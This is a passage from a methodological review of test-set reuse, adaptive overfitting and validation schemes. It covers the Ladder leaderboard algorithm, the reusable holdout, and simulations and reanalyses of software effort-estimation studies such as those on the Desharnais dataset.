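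### Models fixed in advance and models that adapt

All of these biases can arise even if nobody uses an old score to design a new model. Such feedback can add more bias. To see how much, suppose researchers make k *queries* on a test set with n cases, where each query is a request for a model's score.

If they fix all k models before anyone sees a score, a standard argument limits the damage. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from it in their work on prediction contests. The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most

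2k × exp(−2ε²n)

This chance grows in proportion to the number of models but shrinks exponentially as ε increases. Solving for ε gives an error of order √(log k / n). With 20 models and 200 questions, there is at least a 95% probability that every score is within 12.9 points of the truth. With 1,000 models, the margin is 16.3 points. With 10,000 questions, the margin falls to 1.8 points for 20 models and 2.3 points for 1,000 models.

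These are larger than the biases in the table above because they are guarantees for every score at once, while the table gives averages. More exact calculations give better guarantees. Mania and colleagues calculated that ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to test 257,397 models with 75.6% accuracy and have a 95% chance that every score is within one point of the model's true accuracy. Allowing for the similarity between models raised the number of models about fourfold.

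The guarantee fails once scores influence later models. A score on n questions can take n + 1 values, so after k − 1 scores there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible sequences of scores, and a researcher might build a different model after each one. A guarantee has to cover all of those possible models, not just the k that the researcher tests. The logarithm of their number is roughly k × log n, which replaces log k in the formula. Ignoring the factor of log n, the error can be of order √(k / n).

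*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) describes this as an exponential loss in k. Increasing the number of models from 20 to about 160,000 doubles the error bound if the models are fixed in advance, but an increase from 20 to 80 is enough if they are adaptive.

### A majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that achieves an error of this order. A slightly stronger version works like this on a test of 200 yes/no questions whose answers are hidden:

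1. Fill in 100 answer sheets by flipping a coin for every question.
2. Submit each sheet and note its score.
3. If a sheet scores below 50%, invert all its answers, which turns 47% into 53%.
4. Make a final sheet by taking the majority answer to each question across the 100 sheets.

The random sheets score 50% on average, with a standard error of 3.5 points. After the inversions they average 52.8%. On any one question, about 52.8 of the 100 votes should therefore be correct, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority should be right on about 71% of the questions, which is the final sheet's score, although nobody read the questions to make it. On new questions, voting among coin flips in the same way would score 50%.

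On 10,000 questions, the inverted sheets average only 50.4%, and the vote reaches about 53%. When the number of questions (n) is much larger than the number of sheets (k), the gain is roughly 32 points × √(k / n). Blum and Hardt's own version discards the sheets that score below half instead of inverting them. This loses half the information, so their version would reach only about 65% on the 200 questions.

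The 100 random sheets don't depend on the test set, so the guarantee for fixed models covers their scores. Only the final sheet is adaptive, because it combines the results of earlier queries. That one step is enough to overfit the test set, and researchers take a similar step when they test many models and combine those that scored best.

Even so, √(k / n) is a worst case. Researchers don't submit random guesses, and they usually choose models for reasons other than small differences in score. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that heavily reused benchmarks have often stayed useful for longer than the worst case would suggest.

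The attack is also weaker when each question has many possible answers, because a random guess is rarely right and knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the correct one. Feldman and colleagues showed that with m possible answers, an attacker needs at least about m times as many queries for the same gain. On ImageNet, their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 queries, and it needed the detailed outputs of a good classifier to gain that much.

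Effort prediction does not fit this theory well. The bounds assume that researchers see only scores, but anyone can open the Desharnais file and read every project's actual effort. Someone who studies a few bad predictions and changes the method to fix them may learn more from them than from 100 scores, so √(k / n) is not an upper limit for such data. The bounds also require a random sample of cases and errors within a fixed range, and effort datasets have neither. Even if these conditions held, the bound would be too loose to be useful with only 77 projects.

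### The reusable holdout

One defence is to limit what each query reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure called Thresholdout, or the reusable holdout. The researcher can do anything with the training set, but can ask about the hidden test set, the holdout, only through the procedure. Whoever runs it first chooses a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget. Then, for each query:

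1. The procedure computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, to which it has added some noise, it returns the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy plus some noise, and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If the threshold is 4 points and a model scores 70% on the training set and 68% on the holdout, its designer sees 70% and learns only that the two scores are close. If the model scores 80% and 69%, the designer sees a score near 69% and learns that the model overfits, but the noise hides the small differences that the majority-vote attack depends on.

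The proof relies on *differential privacy*, a property developed to protect personal data. It means that replacing any one case in the holdout would barely change the probability of any answer. A researcher who sees only such answers cannot fit a model closely to individual cases. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the procedure detects overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

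Dwork and colleagues tested the idea on random data, with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. Each case had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then predicted the label by a vote among the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. This classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. The holdout's 10,000 cases didn't prevent this overestimate because the analyst had already used them to check 10,000 attributes, which made k as large as n in the bound.

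With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. They point out that ordinary cross-validation would not have solved the problem, because the analyst would still have used the same cases to choose the attributes and to test the final classifier.

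Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 1.4 million holdout cases to guarantee with 95% confidence that 100 answers are all within 10 points of the truth, even with a budget of one. They say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with far less data. But nothing suggests that the method could make a dataset of 77 projects safe to reuse. The noise needed to hide a single project would be larger than most differences between prediction methods.

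### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is simpler and suits a public leaderboard, where people mainly want to know the best score so far. Their Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if it is clearly better than the old record:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 2 points.
2. When a submission arrives, the algorithm computes its error on the hidden test set.
3. If the error is lower than the current record by more than the step size, the algorithm rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it as the new record.
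4. Otherwise, it publishes the old record again.

Suppose the step is 2 points and the record is an error of 30%. Submissions with errors of 29% and 45% both get the answer 30%, while one with 26.3% sets a new record of 26%. Since the error can't fall below zero, there can be only about 50 records, however many submissions people make. The leaderboard's history therefore contains little information about the test set, and few different models can result from it.

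The algorithm weakens the majority-vote attack for the same reason. Even without a minimum step, only about five of 100 random answer sheets would beat all the earlier ones, so the attacker learns something useful from about five sheets instead of 100.

Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions and a test of n questions, the error of the Ladder's published record is at most of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). This bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but it is weak for a small test. Ignoring the logarithm and constants, it is 17 percentage points for 200 questions and about 5 for 10,000. They also proved that no leaderboard can do better than order √(log k / n), and left the gap between the two bounds open. Earlier proofs that accurately answering too many adaptive queries is computationally infeasible do not apply to the Ladder, because it does not try to give an accurate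 score for every submission.

Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own step size, since choosing one before a contest starts can be hard. A new submission must beat the record holder by more than one standard error of the difference between their scores. Both are scored on the same questions, so this standard error is usually smaller than that of either score alone. Blum and Hardt call the rule a heuristic because ordinary significance tests aren't strictly valid when the submissions are adaptive.

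They first tested this version in a simulated attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. The usual method of publishing every score soon became badly biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard. This shows that the Ladder did little harm, but the replay couldn't show whether it prevents overfitting by real contestants, because this contest showed hardly any.

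Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may explain why reuse is sometimes harmless, because researchers who ignore small differences and react only when a model clearly beats the record behave as if they were using the Ladder. But this works less well when many people keep separate records. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that if one contestant holds M accounts, the size of the test set that the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to M. Research groups that share their results could have a similar effect.

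In 2026 researchers began to adapt these ideas to AI agents that improve themselves by testing changes on a benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a method called REUSE, in which the agent learns only whether each change was accepted. The method sets how strong the evidence must be in each test based on the number of sequences of decisions that could have occurred.

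The Ladder's protection also depends on having one definition of "best". *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that report several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, and let users choose how to weight them. Many more submissions can then set a record under some weighting, and each record reveals a little more about the test set. For a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test size still grows only with log k. But once the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, the test size has to grow with √k, as it does when a leaderboard must accurately score every adaptive submission.

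Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They submitted random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. They compared a leaderboard that revealed only new records in the overall score with one that revealed a submission's results on every criterion, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them. They measured how far the best overall score differed between the reused questions and held-out ones. The 90th percentile of this difference over repeated attacks, averaged over the four benchmarks, was 4.1 points with the overall-score leaderboard and 8.4 points with the detailed one. The attacker took first place on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones in 49% of trials with the overall-score leaderboard and 95% with the detailed one.

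These attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Effort researchers also have many definitions of "best". Keung and two colleagues compared methods on 20 datasets with seven measures, which gives 140 separate rankings in which a method could come first.

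## Simulations and re-run validations on effort data

Effort data don't satisfy the assumptions behind the formulas in statistical theory, so several researchers have measured the reliability of effort studies directly. They kept the prediction methods fixed, varied how they tested them, and checked how much the scores changed and whether a different method won. Some used real projects and others used simulated ones.

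### A thousand samples from one population

Invented projects have one big advantage, which is that the researcher knows which method ought to win. Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd (2005), in *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, used them to examine the usual procedure in effort research: one dataset, leave-one-out, and one measure of error. They took a Finnish dataset of 40 projects as their template and fitted this equation to it:

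effort = 5.47 × size^1.05 × random factor

Effort is in hours and size in function points. The random factor averages 1 but varies enough that only about two thirds of projects fall within a factor of 2.2 of the median effort for their size. From this equation they generated 1,000 samples of 40 projects each. On every sample they compared analogy with regression on the logarithm of size, which has the correct form for data generated this way. They counted how often each method had the lower error.

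| How the measure treats each error | Winner in most samples | Share of samples won |
|---|---|---|
| divides it by the actual effort (MMRE) | analogy | 99.4% |
| divides it by the larger of actual and estimate | regression | about 69% |
| leaves it in hours (MAR) | regression | 84.6% |
| divides it by the smaller of actual and estimate | regression | 91.9% |
| divides it by the estimate | regression | 97.2% |

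If two research groups each collect 40 projects from this population and compare the methods by MAR, they will reach opposite conclusions about 26% of the time. If one group uses MMRE and the other MAR, they will disagree about 84% of the time. Nobody in this simulation reuses a dataset, so contradictory results like those in the literature can arise without overfitting to shared projects.

MMRE's bias towards low estimates is large in data as variable as this. A forecaster who always predicted the true median effort for each size would have an expected MMRE of about 78%. Halving every prediction would cut that to about 57%. Myrtveit and colleagues attribute the 99.4% to this bias, because they had tuned analogy to minimise MMRE, while regression estimates the centre of the data.

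That probably explains only part of the result. Analogy averages the recorded efforts of neighbouring projects, so for any fixed number of neighbours its estimates are not especially low on average. Tuning can only pick a number of neighbours that happened to give low estimates in one sample. Some other detail of the set-up may have contributed, and the 99.4% is worth checking with a new simulation.

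The tuning also favoured analogy under the other measures. For each sample, the researchers tried every number of neighbours from one up to the whole sample, kept the number with the lowest leave-one-out error, and compared that same error with the regression's. Nested cross-validation is meant to remove this selection bias, which helped only analogy because regression had no such setting to tune. Myrtveit and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure favours analogy, and point out that analogy still lost on every measure except MMRE. With nested tuning, regression would probably have won more than 84.6% of the samples by MAR.

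They also tried choosing the number of neighbours by one measure, the error divided by the smaller of actual and estimate, and judging that choice by the other measures. The pattern was similar but less consistent. Switching measures doesn't remove the bias, because all the measures are calculated from the same 40 errors, and a setting that scores well by chance on one will usually do so on the others too.

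The simulation uses one population, with size as the only predictor. The researchers expected similar results for regression trees and neural networks but had not tested them. They also didn't check whether the differences within each sample were statistically significant, because most effort studies before 1999 hadn't done so either. Significance tests would have made some of the wrong verdicts inconclusive.

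### How many splits a comparison needs

A researcher with one real dataset can't draw new samples from the population, but can divide the same projects in many ways. Early studies often used only a few random divisions into training and test projects. Kirsopp and Shepperd (2002), in *Making inferences with small numbers of training sets*, showed that results from so few divisions can be almost random, particularly when the methods differ only slightly. They compared configurations of an analogy method on two datasets, using 100 training sets for each. They found conclusions from fewer than five training sets untrustworthy on both datasets, and recommended using more than 20.

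In Ihsine and Ihsine's results on Desharnais, averaging three models gave a lower error than the best single model in 63 of 100 random splits. A researcher who used only one of those splits would have had a 37% chance of reaching the opposite conclusion. Going by the majority result would reduce that chance to about 27% with five splits and about 11% with 21.

Choosing the settings of an analogy method is a typical case where the differences between options are small. Letchmunan, Roper and Wood looked for the best number of neighbours for estimating web projects, using a subset of the ISBSG collection, and concluded that they couldn't select one with confidence.

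### The corrected resampled t-test

More splits of the same dataset don't add any projects, but an ordinary t-test treats each split as new evidence. With enough splits it will declare almost any difference significant. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction in 2003, and Ihsine and Ihsine applied it to effort data:

t = d / √((1/J + n₂/n₁) × s²)

Here d is the average difference in error between two methods over J splits, s² is the variance of the difference across splits, n₁ is the number of training projects, and n₂ is the number of test projects. The ordinary test has only 1/J inside the brackets.

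The extra term allows for the overlap between splits. Suppose the results of any two splits have a correlation of ρ, and a single split's result has variance σ². The variance of the average over J splits is then σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J), which never falls below ρσ² however large J is. But the sample variance s² reflects only the variation that the splits don't share, so it estimates (1 − ρ)σ². Dividing the variance of the average by (1 − ρ)σ² gives 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ). Nadeau and Bengio approximated ρ by the share of the data in the test set. With 30% of the projects in the test set, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 0.3/0.7, which is n₂/n₁.

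For 100 splits of this kind, the ordinary test has 0.01 inside the brackets and the corrected test has about 0.44, so the corrected standard error is about 6.6 times as large. On Desharnais, averaging the three models lowered the error by 0.025 on the logarithmic scale. The published confidence interval implies a t of about 4 under the ordinary test, which looks like overwhelming evidence, but the corrected t of about 0.6 is almost no evidence. Running a million splits instead of 100 would barely change the corrected t.

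### Gains from combining models

Ihsine and Ihsine tested whether combining several estimates is better than relying on the best single method. Their models were regression on log size, analogy with three neighbours, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They combined the estimates in five ways, from a plain average to weights that account for correlations between the models' errors. They compared these combinations with the single method that had performed best on the training projects, since a real user would have to choose a method that way.

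| Dataset | Reduction in average error from combining, across the five rules |
|---|---|
| Desharnais | 5.8% to 6.9% |
| China | 1.3% to 1.6% |
| Maxwell | 2.8% to 8.6% |
| Kitchenham | none (4.5% to 90% worse) |

All five rules lowered the average error on Desharnais, China and Maxwell, but under the corrected test none of the 15 gains was distinguishable from zero. The p-values were between 0.17 and 0.54 even before adjusting for the number of comparisons. An author could still easily present the results as a clear success, because one of the more elaborate rules beat the best single model on 75 of the 100 splits for Desharnais and 83 each for China and Maxwell.

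The Kitchenham dataset also includes the estimates that people at the company recorded at the time, which were far more accurate than any of the models. A plain average of all four sources nearly doubled the error. This increase was the only effect among the 20 comparisons that remained significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

These results show that 63 to 499 projects are too few to establish an improvement of a few percent. Combining models may still help, since the correction is conservative and the average gain was positive for every rule on three datasets, although the rules all combine the same models and so tend to succeed or fail together. Ihsine and Ihsine suggest that many published gains from combining models may be just as fragile, because those gains were tested as if repeated splits were independent. Both work for Inovionix, which sells planning software based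 partly on their own framework, but they used standard models and none of the gains they reported was significant.

### Leave-one-out and time order

Random splits and leave-one-out both allow a model to learn from projects that finished after the one it is predicting. Sigweni and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They used three versions of effort prediction by analogy, which either counted all attributes equally, dropped attributes that didn't seem to help, or gave each attribute its own weight. They tested all three by leave-one-out and by grow-one-at-a-time, their form of time-ordered validation.

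The researchers used the 77 complete Desharnais projects and 406 projects from a Finnish consultancy's collection. The Finnish dataset in the simulation was much smaller, with 40 projects. They chose Desharnais partly because it was common. In an earlier review, 15 of 19 studies on choosing or weighting attributes for prediction by analogy had used it. To limit bias, one researcher ran the experiments, another replaced the names of the methods with codes, and the third analysed the coded results.

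| Absolute error in person-hours | Leave-one-out | Time-ordered | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desharnais, mean (MAR) | 2,160 | 2,456 | 14% |
| Desharnais, median | 1,357 | 1,576 | 16% |
| Finnish, mean (MAR) | 2,646 | 3,920 | 48% |
| Finnish, median | 1,359 | 1,923 | 41% |

The errors also varied more under time-ordered validation on both datasets. Because a few errors are enormous, the researchers used a robust test that ignores the most extreme values. The difference between the schemes was only just significant on Desharnais (p = 0.047), but the evidence was very strong on the Finnish data (p close to zero). There was also some sign on the Finnish data that the difference was larger for some versions of analogy than for others (p = 0.046), so the choice of scheme might affect which version looks best. There was no sign of this on Desharnais (p = 0.67).

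Both increases are larger than most of the gains from combining models. An author who reports leave-one-out results could therefore overstate a method's accuracy in real use by more than the improvement they claim.

Some of the 14% increase probably comes from smaller training sets rather than from withholding later projects. On Desharnais, leave-one-out always trains on 76 projects, while time-ordered validation trains on between 3 and 76, or about 40 on average. For 17 of the 74 time-ordered predictions, the model had fewer than 20 projects to learn from. A company with plenty of records wouldn't see this part of the increase. Repeating leave-one-out with random training sets of the same sizes as the time-ordered ones would separate the two effects.

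Small files explain the Finnish result less well. Only 17 of those 403 predictions used fewer than 20 projects, yet the increase was more than three times as large. Changes in how companies worked over the years, or in which companies contributed projects, seem more likely explanations.

A check by Ihsine and Ihsine also suggests that the early predictions matter on Desharnais. They split the projects by completion year, with 58 for training and the later 19 for testing. The chosen single model had an error of 0.355 on the logarithmic scale, lower than its average of 0.428 on random splits, so with a reasonably large training set, predicting later projects was no harder than predicting random ones. This is weak evidence, because the 19 later projects may have been easier and the two studies measured error differently. The split by year did change the ranking. The plain average of three models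 was 5.8% better than the single model on random splits but 1.6% worse on the later projects, while two of the more elaborate rules kept gains of about 5%.

The time-ordered scheme is an approximation. The Desharnais dataset records the year each project finished but not the date, so Sigweni and colleagues put projects from the same year in random order. Of the 77 projects, 28 finished in 1986. They also didn't check whether the projects used for a prediction had finished before the new one started. A manager making an estimate would often have had even less information than the scheme provides.

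In an earlier 2010 study, Stephen MacDonell and Martin Shepperd compared leave-one-out and time-ordered validation on 16 projects and also found significant differences. But Shepperd worked on both studies, and 16 projects is a very small sample.

### No effect in the ISBSG data

By contrast, Lokan and Mendes (2009), in *Using Chronological Splitting to Compare Cross- and Single-company Effort Models*, found that neither splitting projects by date nor the choice of splitting date affected accuracy. They compared chronological splits with random ones, using 450 projects from a single company and 741 from other companies, all from the ISBSG collection. They fitted regressions by hand, adding predictors one at a time. In the chronological splits, a training project had to finish before the test project started, which is a stricter rule than the one Sigweni and colleagues used.

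Lokan and Mendes (2009) compared two ways of respecting time order in a companion study of 906 ISBSG projects, *Investigating the use of chronological split for software effort estimation*. One way built a separate training set for each test project, and the other split all the projects at a single date. They found no significant difference between the two. Models with a later splitting date were more accurate, perhaps because they had more training projects or because the later test projects were easier to predict. They recommended splitting by date.

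The results may differ because the ISBSG studies had far more projects than Desharnais, so a chronological split still left a large training set, or because they used regression instead of analogy. Regression estimates an overall relationship between size and effort, which may change slowly, while analogy relies on a few individual projects and may suffer more when the most recent ones are missing. No study here ran both methods on both collections, so we can't tell which difference matters. Finding no effect also doesn't prove that there is none, particularly when the errors vary so much.

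Sigweni and colleagues argue that the disagreement hardly affects what researchers should do. If leave-one-out is sometimes too optimistic, and nobody can tell in advance when, the time-ordered test is the safer choice. This seems right, but only for datasets that record dates, and many don't.

### The dispute over leave-one-out, k-fold and the bootstrap

Even researchers who ignore dates disagree about how to divide the data. Myrtveit and colleagues chose leave-one-out because it resembles what a manager does. A manager with n past projects would use all of them to estimate the next one, and leave-one-out uses n − 1. On the 77 Desharnais projects, leave-one-out trains each model on 76 projects. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on nearly as many, 69 or 70, but two-fold trains on only 38 or 39.

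Menzies, Port and colleagues (2005), in *Validation methods for calibrating software effort models*, recommended against leave-one-out validation for calibrating COCOMO to local data. They preferred holding out projects incrementally in random order, repeated enough times for a statistical test.

Eight years later, Menzies took the opposite position. In *Software effort models should be assessed via leave-one-out validation* (2013), he and Ekrem Kocaguneli argued that leave-one-out should be the standard. It was the least biased scheme in their experiments on effort datasets. Whigham and colleagues wrote in 2015 that this recommendation had not yet influenced the field, and they built their own software to support leave-one-out, k-fold and repeated random splits.

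The usual objection to leave-one-out is that its estimates have high variance. It gives the same answer on every run, so the researcher can't see from rerunning it that another 77 projects might give quite a different figure. In an influential 1995 comparison on real datasets, Ron Kohavi found that ten folds gave the best compromise between bias and variance. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) also recommends ten folds, and adds that repeating k-fold with new random divisions can make the estimate more precise while keeping the bias small. Kohavi studied methods that sort cases into classes, though, so his finding may not apply to predicting hours of work.

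The third option is the *bootstrap*. The researcher draws n projects at random from a dataset of n, putting each one back before the next draw, so some projects are drawn more than once and, on average, about 36.8% are never drawn. The *out-of-sample bootstrap* trains a model on the drawn projects, tests it on the ones left out, and averages the results over many draws. The *ordinary bootstrap* tests on the whole original dataset, including the projects used for training, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

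Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues, in *An Empirical Comparison of Model Validation Techniques for Defect Prediction Models*, published the largest comparison of these schemes in software engineering. Defect prediction means identifying the parts of a program that are likely to contain bugs. Its datasets can have thousands of rows, so the researchers could treat a large dataset almost as a population. For each of 18 systems, they did the following 1,000 times:

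1. Draw a small sample from the dataset.
2. Estimate a model's accuracy within the sample, using each of 12 validation schemes.
3. Train the model on the whole sample and measure its accuracy on the rows outside it.
4. Record how far each estimate was from that accuracy.

The worst choice was a holdout, a single random split into training and test data. Its estimates had 46% to 229% more bias than those of the best schemes, and 53% to 863% more variance. It was also popular. Of the 183 defect-prediction papers that used a validation scheme, 83 used a holdout, 89 used k-fold, 10 used leave-one-out and one used the bootstrap.

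Across three kinds of model, the out-of-sample bootstrap had the least bias overall, and the ordinary bootstrap was the most stable. Because a stable estimate can still be wrong, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues recommend the out-of-sample version as the best balance of bias and stability. Two other versions, which correct their estimates using the model's score on its own training data, worked well for simple models but badly for random forests. A random forest fits its training data almost perfectly, so that score contains little information about new cases.

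In one example, applying all 12 schemes to the same 300 program modules gave accuracy estimates from 0.58 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Repeating ten-fold cross-validation 100 times gave estimates from 0.56 to 0.67 on samples of 300 modules and from 0.69 to 0.70 on samples of 1,000. Most effort datasets have far fewer than 300 projects.

This study hardly tested leave-one-out, so it doesn't refute Kocaguneli and Menzies. Several of its accuracy measures make no sense for a single case. For instance, *precision* is the share of flagged modules that are defective, so it can't be calculated when the only test module isn't flagged. The researchers therefore assessed leave-one-out only on the squared error of the predicted probabilities, where it was often among the less biased schemes. Effort prediction doesn't have this problem, because each project has its own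 error in hours.

For effort data, the evidence against a single random split is much stronger than the evidence for any one alternative. Leave-one-out, repeated ten-fold and the out-of-sample bootstrap often give similar answers, and all three ignore time order. Sigweni and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Isaksson and three others concluded that cross-validation and the bootstrap are both unreliable on small samples. They concluded that the only rigorous and practical alternative is a separate test set with a confidence interval. With 77 projects, setting aside a test set would leave too few for either training or testing.

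### Applying these results to published papers

A simulation can show how often a procedure picks the wrong method, but not how often this happened in published papers. The published rate depends on which measures and validation schemes researchers used, how many methods they tried, and which results they left out. The simulation gives a good reason to distrust old papers in which a new method beat regression by MMRE, but it can't identify which of those methods were worse than regression. The simulated population also follows the regression's equation exactly, and real projects may not.

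Some evidence suggests that published conclusions varied with the choice of validation scheme. A 2007 review by Kitchenham and two colleagues compared predictions based on a company's own data with predictions based on data from other companies. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues in *Measuring the Heterogeneity of Cross-company Dataset*, the reviewers could be sure that a company's own data gave significantly better predictions only where the company had fewer than 20 projects and the study used leave-one-out. Because the small datasets and leave-one-out occurred together, either could be responsible for the result, or neither.

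The re-run validations have a different limitation, which is that the 14% increase on Desharnais can't simply be added to every leave-one-out error published for that dataset. The figure averages over three versions of analogy, depends on how many projects were on file at the start, and is barely significant. Regression might lose less accuracy, as it seems to have done on the ISBSG data.

None of these studies measures adaptive overfitting. In the simulation, every sample was new, and nobody chose a method after seeing earlier results on the same sample. Sigweni and colleagues used Desharnais, a heavily reused dataset, but they tested the same methods on the same projects under both leave-one-out and time-ordered validation. If years of work on Desharnais had shaped analogy to suit its 77 projects, analogy's scores would be too good under both schemes, and comparing them would not reveal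 the overfitting.

A simulation could measure overfitting to a shared dataset if it modeled the researchers as well as the data. It would generate one dataset of 77 projects and have a long series of simulated authors each modify the best method so far and test it on those projects. It would then compare the final best method's score with its accuracy on thousands of new projects from the same population. The result would depend on how closely the simulated authors followed earlier scores, and the surveys of the literature don't report how closely real authors did.

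## Reanalyses and replications of published effort results

To find out why a paper's reported accuracy was too high, other researchers can recalculate its scores with a better measure, add a baseline, or rerun its code. They have done this for only a handful of effort studies, but they usually found the cause.

The best-known reanalysis is Shepperd and MacDonell's 2012 study, which introduced standardised accuracy (SA) and re-examined three published papers. They chose the papers mainly for convenience, and Shepperd had co-authored all three. The sample therefore can't show how common faults in published conclusions are, although the two researchers wrote that it was "depressingly easy" to find them.

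### Two methods worse than guessing

The first paper, from 2005, compared two versions of estimation by analogy on 16 telecommunications projects. Both took the productivity of a similar past project and applied it to the size of the new one. The second version also moved that productivity towards the average, because an unusually productive project probably owes some of its productivity to luck. This version had the lower error, which seemed to confirm an earlier finding by Magne Jørgensen and colleagues.

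| Method | MAR | SA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain analogy | 331.6 | −17 |
| Analogy adjusted towards the average | 291.6 | −3 |
| Random guessing, median round | 283.0 | 0 |
| Random guessing, best one round in twenty | 210.8 or less | 26 or more |

Both methods did worse than random guessing. The original paper gave no baseline, so its readers could not tell that a mean absolute residual (MAR) of 291.6 was poor.

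The adjustment reduced the error by 12%, but this is weak evidence that it improves a method that works. If estimates are erratic and contain little information, almost any adjustment that pulls them towards the middle will reduce their average error. Shepperd and MacDonell also caution against dismissing either method in general, because both versions assumed that effort is proportional to size, which is unusual for analogy.

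Random guessing is a weak baseline. In the six-project example, a forecaster who ignored size and predicted each project's effort as the median of the other five would have an SA of about 30.

### A ranking that MMRE reversed

The second paper was Shepperd and Schofield's 1997 study presenting their analogy tool, ANGEL. They compared it with stepwise regression, which adds and drops predictors automatically, on nine datasets with 275 projects in total. Analogy did at least as well as regression on all nine. The reanalysis recalculated the results for one of them, the 18-project Telecom dataset.

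| Method | MMRE | MAR | SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 38.8% | 136.0 | 49.5 |
| Stepwise regression | 85.6% | 124.7 | 53.7 |

Analogy looks more than twice as accurate as regression by MMRE, but regression is slightly more accurate by MAR. The difference in absolute errors is far from significant (p = 0.71), so these 18 projects give no reason to prefer either method.

One project that took 992 units of effort shows how this happened. Analogy predicted 123. The error on this project makes up more than a third of analogy's total absolute error but only about an eighth of its total relative error, because MMRE divides the error by the project's large actual effort.

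Shepperd and Schofield knew at the time of their study that MMRE treats overestimates and underestimates differently. In *Estimating software project effort using analogies*, Shepperd (2025) recalls that they used it anyway because other researchers did, which made the results easier to compare. Shepperd now considers this a weak argument that can leave a field "mired in the past".

The reanalysis does not settle the results for the other eight datasets, and nobody can now repeat the whole study exactly. Shepperd reports that some of the data have disappeared and that the original ANGEL software, written in Visual Basic for Windows NT and 95, no longer runs. In a later review of 65 studies, analogy beat regression in 36 comparisons and lost in 4. Those results would be weaker evidence for analogy if many of the comparisons used MMRE, which strongly favoured analogy in the simulation by Myrtveit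 and colleagues.

### Searching for the best attributes and projects

In the third paper, *Case and Feature Subset Selection in Case-Based Software Project Effort Prediction*, Kirsopp and Shepperd tried to improve analogy by selecting the data it used. They first searched for the attributes that gave the best estimates. They then also searched for the past projects worth keeping, so that unusual or badly recorded ones would not distort the estimates. They reported major improvements in accuracy. The table gives the reanalysed results for the 77 complete Desharnais projects.

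| Version of analogy | MAR (person-hours) | SA | Effect size over plain analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2,265 | 45 | – |
| Selected attributes | 1,794 | 57 | 0.18 |
| Selected attributes and projects | 1,346 | 68 | 0.35 |

The effect size is the reduction in MAR divided by the standard deviation of plain analogy's absolute errors. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Both improvements were statistically significant (p = 0.035 and p < 0.0001), but Shepperd and MacDonell concluded that the first was too small to matter in practice and the second was worthwhile only "at the margin". Even the best version had a medium effect size, 0.66, compared with random guessing.

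This criticism seems too harsh. The second search cut the average error by 919 hours per project, or 41%, which most companies would welcome. The effect size is small because the errors vary enormously from project to project, but that doesn't make the reduction less valuable. A more serious question is whether a company would get the same reduction on new projects.

That depends on whether the researchers scored the final choice on projects that the search had not used. The reanalysis doesn't report this, but a companion study suggests that they did not. Kirsopp, Shepperd and Hart (2002), in *Search Heuristics, Case-Based Reasoning and Software Project Effort Prediction*, searched for the best attributes on 407 Finnish projects. They started with 90 attributes and removed those with missing values or with information that only becomes available later, which left 43. They measured each subset's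 leave-one-out error over all 407 projects and reported the lowest error that each search found as its result.

| Search | Subsets tried | MMRE of the best subset |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 43 attributes) | 1 | 50.8% |
| Random subsets | 4,028 | 35.6% |
| Hill climbing from 113 random starts | 74,433 | 15.3% |
| Forward selection | 243 | 13.1% |

Hill climbing repeatedly adds or drops whichever attribute reduces the error most. Forward selection starts with no attributes and only adds them. With both methods, leave-one-out kept each project out of its own prediction. But the project's actual effort still helped decide which attributes the method used, and no project was left for a final test.

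Nested cross-validation would have avoided this. With forward selection testing 243 subsets for each of the 407 projects, it would have taken about 99,000 evaluations, only a third more than the researchers used for hill climbing.

Some of the improvement is probably real. Analogy depends on distances between projects, and irrelevant attributes distort those distances, so removing them should help. Luck alone is unlikely to have reduced the error from 51% to 13% over 407 projects. But the experiment can't measure how much of the reduction would remain on new projects.

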